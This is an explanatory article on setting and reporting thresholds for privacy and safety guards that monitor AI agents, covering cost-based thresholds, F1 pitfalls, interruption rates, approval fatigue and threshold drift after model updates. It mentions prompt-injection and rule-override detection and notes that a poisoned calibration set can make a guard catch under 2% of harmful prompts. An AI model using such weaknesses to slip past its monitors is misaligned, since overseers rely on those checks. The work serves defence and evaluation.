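High agreement with people doesn't by itself show that a judge's labels can be trusted. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), a test of personalised chat assistants, the judge agreed with a human reviewer on 93 of 100 conversations. Both counted a leak only if the assistant revealed the core details of a secret completely and explicitly. Ruling out hints makes agreement easier but excludes some real leaks. If only a few of the 100 conversations contained leaks, a judge that always answered "no leak" could also have agreed just as often.

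### Counting by action or by run

Even with perfect labels, researchers have to decide whether to count leaks by call, task or sequence. In PrivacyFlow's benchmark, a sequence contains about six tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash made about 13 tool calls per task. A single leaking call therefore counts as 1 of about 75 calls, 1 of about 6 tasks, or the whole sequence. The table shows the share of tasks and of sequences without a detected leak.

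| Agent | Tasks | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.5% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with PrivacyFlow | 95.0% | 75.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 68.1% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K2 with PrivacyFlow | 90.7% | 58.8% |

PrivacyFlow improves Gemini 3.8 Flash's result by 5.5 points when counted by task and by 22.2 points when counted by sequence. Both figures come from the same runs, and the number of failures falls by about half in each case.

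A guard's F1 also depends on whether it is scored by action or by run. Suppose an agent completes 100 runs of 20 actions each, and 40 of the runs contain one violation each. Guards A and B check every action with their usual error rates, and their errors are independent. When scored by run, a guard catches a run with a violation if it flags any action in that run.

| Unit | Share with a violation | Guard A: F1 | Guard B: F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
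|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 2% | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Run | 40% | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

Both guards score higher when results are counted by run, mainly because violations make up a larger share of runs than of actions. But Guard A is then barely better than flagging every run, because it raises at least one false alarm in 89% of the clean runs. Counting by run also treats a violation as caught when the guard misses it but flags a harmless action in the same run.

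A stricter rule counts a run as protected only if no leak gets through. If a guard had blocked 39 of the 40 or so calls that contained the OhmyNews writer's email address, its per-call recall would be about 97.5%. It would still get no credit for that run under the stricter rule, because a search service would have received the address.

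## How should an operating point be chosen and reported?

The right threshold for a guard depends on how much harm a missed leak does compared with a false alarm. Developers who can roughly quantify this can calculate the threshold; otherwise, they can limit one kind of error and make the other as rare as possible.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a guard gives an action a probability q of being a violation. Letting the action through has an expected cost of q × cFN, where cFN is the cost of a missed leak. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × cFP, where cFP is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is therefore at least as cheap when:

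q ≥ cFP / (cFP + cFN)

Maria, who would answer 50 needless questions to keep her diagnosis from her employer, needs a guard that flags any action with at least a 1 in 51 chance (about 2%) of being a violation. A company that would accept only one false alarm for each leak prevented should set the threshold at 50%.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general rule in which correct decisions can also have costs. A question from a guard takes up the user's time even when the action really is a leak. Maria's threshold barely moves when that cost is included, from 1/51 to 1/50. If a missed leak were only twice as bad as a question, the threshold would move from 1/3 to 1/2. Elkan adds that costs don't have to be in money, and that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Maria's guard should likewise often stop an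 email that is probably fine.

The rule works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. ShieldGemma's scores seem to understate the risk, so applying the rule to them directly would flag too few actions. With labelled data, a developer can check how often actions with a given score are violations and correct the scores. Alternatively, the developer can add up the harm from all the errors at each possible threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest total, which requires only that the scores rank actions well.

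Scores that are accurate on a test set can still be too high in use, where violations are usually rarer. Elkan gives a correction for this, which is simplest in terms of odds, meaning q/(1 − q):

odds in use = odds on the test × [p′/(1 − p′)] / [p/(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of violations in the test and p′ is the share in use. If 20% of actions in the test are violations and 1% of actions in use are, an action in use that scores 0.50 has about a 4% chance of being a violation. To flag actions with at least a 2% chance of being violations in use, Maria's guard would need a threshold of 0.33 on its original scores. The correction assumes that violations and permitted actions each look the same in use as they did in the test.

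### What tuning for F1 assumes

A developer who picks the threshold with the highest F1 also accepts the relative weight that F1 implies for missed leaks and false alarms. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that when scores are accurate probabilities, this threshold is half the best F1 the classifier can reach. A guard with a best F1 of 0.80 would therefore have a threshold of 40% and let through an email with a 39% chance of improperly revealing Maria's diagnosis, although she would want it stopped even if the chance were 2%.

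Tuning for F1 also makes the decision to flag an action depend on the other actions in the test. Lipton and colleagues consider a case with a 10% probability of being positive. If every other case in the batch has a lower probability, the F1-optimal rule flags it. If the batch is large and all the others have a probability of 50%, the best F1 is close to 2/3, the threshold is about 1/3, and the same case is not flagged. Under the cost rule, the threshold would be the same in both batches.

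Tuning for F1 can make a guard flag everything when its scores carry no information. Suppose a guard can't tell proper from improper disclosures of medical data, so it gives every medical disclosure the same score, equal to the share p that are violations. Flagging all of them gives the best F1 available, 2p/(1 + p). The threshold that maximizes F1 is half of that, p/(1 + p), which is slightly below p, so every disclosure is above it. At a prevalence of 1%, a guard tuned for F1 would block all medical disclosures and have an F1 of about 0.02. With Maria's costs, the threshold would be about 2% and the guard would flag none of them.

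Lipton and colleagues found that this can happen in practice when a system has many categories, as in software that labels medical articles by choosing from 26,853 subjects. If the software has no useful information about a rare label, choosing thresholds to maximize macro F1 makes it assign that label frequently. A developer who tunes a privacy guard separately for each type of data could get the same result for the rarest types.

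### Which guard is cheaper?

The cost rule can also choose between guards that have only one operating point each. A guard's expected cost per action is:

p × (1 − R) × cFN + (1 − p) × FPR × cFP

Setting this equal for Guards A and B gives the weight at which they do equally well, where weight means the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed leak. As before, Guard A is better above a weight of 1.5 at 20% prevalence and above about 37 at 1%. The table adds two options, using no guard and stopping every action, and shows the range of weights for which each option is best.

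| Share of violations | No guard | Guard B | Guard A | Stop everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.07 | 0.07 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 72 | Above 72 |
| 1% | Below 1.8 | 1.8 to 37 | 37 to 1,770 | Above 1,770 |
| 0.1% | Below 18 | 18 to 375 | 375 to 17,900 | Above 17,900 |

Maria considers one leak as bad as 50 false alarms, so she should use Guard A when 20% or 1% of actions are violations, and Guard B when 0.1% are. The company that considers a leak as bad as one false alarm should use Guard B at 20%. At 1%, either guard's false alarms would do the company more harm than the leaks that guard prevents.

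The boundaries move like this because, as Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) explain, costs and prevalence affect the best choice only through their combined ratio, which here is the odds of a violation multiplied by the price. The odds fall from 1:4 at a prevalence of 20% to 1:99 at 1%, a factor of about 25, so the break-even price rises by the same factor.

A developer rarely knows exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one leak, but the ranges in the table are wide. At a prevalence of 1%, a developer should choose Guard A whether they think a leak is as bad as 100 false alarms or 1,000. Uncertainty about prevalence can matter more, since a change from 1% to 0.1% would change Maria's choice.

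### When nobody can price a leak

Organisations that can't agree on a price, or don't want to put one on a patient's diagnosis, can instead cap one error rate and choose the guard or threshold that does best on the other. Only Guard B meets a 2% cap on the false positive rate, and only Guard A meets a 90% minimum for recall.

The easiest way to set a cap on the false positive rate is to base it on how much interruption people will accept. If an agent takes 200 permitted actions a day and its user will tolerate one needless question a day, the rate can be at most 0.5%.

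A cap on the false positive rate still implies a judgment about how bad a missed leak is compared with a false alarm, although nobody has to state it. Guard C from the earlier example has a false positive rate of 1% at a threshold of 2.33. An action with that score is about 14 times as likely to occur among violations as among permitted actions. At a prevalence of 20%, setting the threshold there makes sense only if a missed leak is as bad as about 0.3 false alarms. At a prevalence of 1%, it makes sense if a missed leak is as bad as about 7 false alarms. The same cap can therefore be much too strict where leaks are common.

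Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, combine a cap with F1. They choose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a false positive rate of at most 1%. Their detector, Gate, looks for prompt injection and related attacks, not privacy leaks. They also appear to have a commercial interest in the results, since they use Constellation Network email addresses, direct some of their caveats at customers, and rank Gate against Lakera Guard, which they describe as a commercial competitor. They tested it on 12,111 samples from 16 public datasets:

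| Threshold | F1 | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 with the cap | 97.4% | 99.6% | 95.4% | 1.0% |
| Highest F1 without the cap | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 4.2% |

Without the cap, Gate has a higher F1 but flags about four times as many harmless samples. The extra false alarms barely lower F1 because most of the test samples are attacks. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 84.4%, which means that about 73% of the samples are attacks. If only 1% were attacks, the same error rates would give a higher F1 with the cap (about 65%) than without it (about 32%).

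Goehausen and Sousa chose 1% because, they say, users report alert fatigue above roughly that rate and start to ignore or bypass the detector. They call it a deployment choice, not a theoretical constant. That seems right, because the number of interruptions also depends on how many actions the agent takes.

A precision target needs more care because precision depends on prevalence. OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates a tool that automatically adjusts thresholds until precision and recall both reach 90%. The guide also recommends roughly balanced test sets. On a balanced set, a guard that just meets both targets has a false positive rate of 10%. At a prevalence of 1%, its precision would be about 8%. A target for the false positive rate wouldn't have this problem.

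The demonstration uses 16 prompts, eight of which are attempts to make the model ignore its rules. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 raised recall from 75% (six of the eight) to 100%. The tool then scored the new threshold on the same 16 prompts. A guard with a true recall of 70% would catch all eight about 6% of the time, so the perfect score isn't strong evidence that the guard meets the target.

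The same run also lowered the threshold of a second guard, which checks for off-topic requests, from 0.95 to 0.85. This apparently happened because the test file had no labels for that guard, so the tool treated its recall as zero. Automatic tuning needs a check that each guard has labelled examples of requests it should flag and requests it should allow.

### One threshold for several kinds of data

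A single threshold can produce very different error rates on emails, calendar entries and web forms. Goehausen and Sousa test for this by finding each dataset's own threshold for a 1% false positive rate, then calculating how far these thresholds spread around the shared one. A large spread means the shared threshold is too strict for some datasets and too lenient for others.

They plot the spread without stating its size, but some of their other results suggest that Gate's shared threshold doesn't suit every dataset. On BIPIA, which has 125 samples, F1 was 80.2% at the shared threshold and 91.9% at a threshold chosen for that dataset. On ILION-Bench, which has 400 samples, the figures were 74.6% and 83.6%. The scores at the dataset-specific thresholds are slightly too high because the researchers chose each threshold on the same samples they scored.

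The paper's threshold stability check shows how little F1 can help in choosing a threshold. Goehausen and Sousa trained the detector five times on different parts of the data and each time chose the threshold with the highest F1. The five thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, but F1 on the held-out part was always between 98.5% and 98.7%. They describe the thresholds as tightly clustered, but a more natural reading is that F1 was nearly flat over a wide range, so small differences between samples decided which threshold scored highest.

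### Errors over a whole task

Even a guard with a low false positive rate (FPR) per action can be likely to interrupt a long task. If its errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a task of n permitted actions at least once is 1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ.

| False positive rate per action | Tasks of 10 actions interrupted | Tasks of 50 actions interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 10.6% (Guard A) | 67% | 99.6% |
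| 1.25% (Guard B) | 12% | 47% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

Guard A interrupts about two in three ten-action tasks that involve no violation. Even a guard that just meets a 1% cap on the false positive rate would interrupt more than a third of 50-action tasks with no violation. To interrupt no more than 5% of those 50-action tasks, a developer needs a guard with a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

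The chance of missing at least one leak also rises with the number of leaks in a task. If a task contains three separate leaks, Guard A catches all three 86% of the time and Guard B 34%.

Real errors are probably not independent, because a guard that wrongly flags one email to a clinic is likely to flag the next one too. In the extreme case, a guard would flag either every action in a permitted task or none. Guard A would then interrupt only 10.6% of permitted ten-action tasks, but ten times each. The true share should lie between 10.6% and 67%, and a developer can measure it by running the guard on complete tasks.

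### Log, redact, ask or block

The calculations so far treat every flag alike, but a guard can respond in different ways at different scores. Suppose a missed leak costs Maria 50, a question costs 1 whatever the answer, and blocking a permitted email costs 10 because she may lose an appointment. Suppose too that she always answers questions correctly. The expected costs are then:

| Response | Expected cost | Cheapest when q is |
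|---|---|---|
| Allow | 50q | Below 2% |
| Ask | 1 | 2% to 90% |
| Block | 10 × (1 − q) | Above 90% |

Without the option of asking, the guard should block everything above 17%. Asking therefore replaces many of the blocks that would have been mistakes.

This depends on Maria reading the questions. If she approves half of all leaks without noticing, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 25q, which is lower than that of the other responses only when q is between 4% and 26%. If she approves everything, asking is never worthwhile.

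Evidence from coding agents suggests that people stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that the way users review actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do. These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people don't file reports when it works.

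Approvals are also poor evidence that a flag was a false alarm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on software practitioners' permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. If so, a developer who used approvals as labels would count some real leaks as permitted and raise the threshold because of them. The paper suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo, which would include most disclosures to outsiders.

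*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares some ways for agents to ask for approval less often. Users can approve a whole plan instead of each step, or always allow a type of action. The second option reduces fatigue but lets the agent do more unchecked. The paper finds that only risk-adaptive screening, which adjusts the checks to the risk, is said to offer both low fatigue and high security, and that no product had adopted it. Claude Code's auto mode is arguably close to it, since a classifier checks actions in the user's place.

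The wording of the question also matters. Maria needs to know who would be told and what they would learn, so "Tell your employer that you have epilepsy?" is a better question than "Allow this action?"

Redaction suits messages in which only one detail is improper, such as a reply with a session time and a credit score. In OpenAI's guide, the personal-data check masks what it finds by default and blocks the message only if the developer turns on a separate setting. Masking does less harm than blocking when the rest of the message is useful, so a guardrail can mask at a lower score than it blocks.

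Logging an action doesn't stop it but adds very little burden, so a guard can log actions at scores far below the threshold for asking the user. A developer who has people label a random sample of the allowed actions can also estimate how many leaks the guard misses and how common violations are in actual use.

The costs also depend on the data and the recipient. These figures are invented, but the pattern is general:

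| Disclosure | Cost of a missed leak | Cost of a false alarm | Flag at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis to an employer | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Lunch preference to a colleague | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Diagnosis to a clinic | 5 | 10 | 67% |

An email about epilepsy is less likely to be a violation if it goes to a clinic than if it goes to an employer, and a good guard's score will reflect that. The threshold should reflect only differences in the harm that errors cause. A developer who also raises the threshold for clinics because they usually have a right to the information is counting the recipient twice.

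Each extra threshold needs its own labelled examples, and a rare combination of data and recipient may have only a handful. If the scores are reasonably accurate, setting the threshold according to how harmful each type of error is is safer than searching for the best threshold on so few examples.

### Rechecking the threshold after a model update

A threshold chosen for one version of a model can be badly wrong for the next. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested this with guards that read a language model's activations, as NeuroFilter does, but look for harmful prompts instead of privacy violations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a later version without changing the guard or the threshold.

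They made 18 such comparisons in two groups of nine. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the comparisons in the first group. In the second, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The table shows the largest rise and the one large fall.

| Update | False positive rate | Recall | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base version to instruction-tuned version | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
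| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | Fell by roughly 95% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

If the guard's errors were independent, it would interrupt about 81% of harmless ten-prompt tasks after the first of these updates, instead of 10%. After the second, it would miss 63.5% of harmful prompts instead of 26.2%, and users would probably notice only fewer interruptions.

The area under the ROC curve barely changed in either case, so a developer who monitored only that number would have missed both failures. For example, if an update added 1 to all of Guard C's scores, its area would still be 0.921, but at a threshold of 2.33 its false positive rate would rise from 1% to 9% and its recall from 37% to 75%.

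Most comparisons in the first group are between a base model and the version its developer trained to follow instructions. That is probably a bigger change than most deployers would make to a model with a working guard. The second group is mainly new releases and further training of models that already follow instructions, which is closer to a routine update. Shire and Kim caution that the groups also differ in their data and input format, so the kind of update may not explain the difference between them.

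The remedy is to keep a set of harmless prompts, score them again with the updated model, and move the threshold so that it flags 1% of them. In the first group, this brought the average false positive rate to within about 2% of its target without any new labels. It doesn't guarantee the old recall, however. After the largest rise in the table, recall was 35.1% with the reset threshold, compared with 39.6% before the update. To measure recall, the developer also needs a stored set of labelled violations.

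The stored prompts also need protection. When the researchers added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000, the reset raised the threshold so high that the guard caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

Privacy guards of other designs may react differently but could have similar problems. A guard that runs on a hosted language model can change when the provider updates that model. If the agent's own model changes, the guard stays the same, but the messages it checks are worded differently and the share that leak private information may change. A new privacy policy changes which actions are violations, so the old labels need checking too.

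### What a report should contain

Published results often leave out the numbers needed to choose an operating point. Among the results that Goehausen and Sousa collected for rival detectors, F1 and recall were the most common measures and the false positive rate was the least common.

Reporting the four counts takes one line, and OpenAI's guide does it for each guardrail. Its personal-data check has an F1 of 100%, but the counts show that the test contained only four examples with personal data. A check that finds half of all such examples would find all four about 6% of the time. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* can also compare models by area under the ROC curve and by precision at chosen levels of recall. Recall at stated false positive rates would be more useful to a deployer, because precision depends on the mix of cases in the test.

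The table shows a completed report for Guard A, based on its test on 1,000 actions. As in the earlier example, all ten missed leaks involve medical information. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Guard A |
|---|---|
| Unit counted | One agent action |
| Counts | 190 caught leaks, 10 missed leaks, 85 false alarms, 715 cleared actions |
| Prevalence in the test | 20% |
| Threshold and how the developer set it | Not stated |
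| Recall | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.97) |
| False positive rate | 10.6% (8.7% to 13.0%) |
| Recall at false positive rates of 1% and 5% | Not stated |
| Precision | 0.69 (0.63 to 0.74), or about 0.08 at a prevalence of 1% |
| F1 | 0.80 (about 0.77 to 0.83) |
| F1 from flagging everything | 0.33 |
| Medical information | 0 of 10 leaks caught |
| All other information | 190 of 190 leaks caught |
| Permitted tasks of ten actions interrupted | About 67%, if errors are independent |

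A real report should also describe who labelled the actions, how often the labellers agreed, and how many of the permitted actions resemble violations.

Guard A would be unsuitable for a hospital, whatever its F1, because the results by category show that it caught none of the ten leaks of medical information. Ten is a small sample, but after ten misses, the guard's true recall on medical information is very unlikely to be above about 30%.

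A buyer who finds 85 false alarms too many needs the two missing entries, the threshold and the recall at lower false positive rates. Without them, the buyer can't tell whether Guard A would still catch more leaks than Guard B if it were adjusted to raise only as many false alarms as Guard B.
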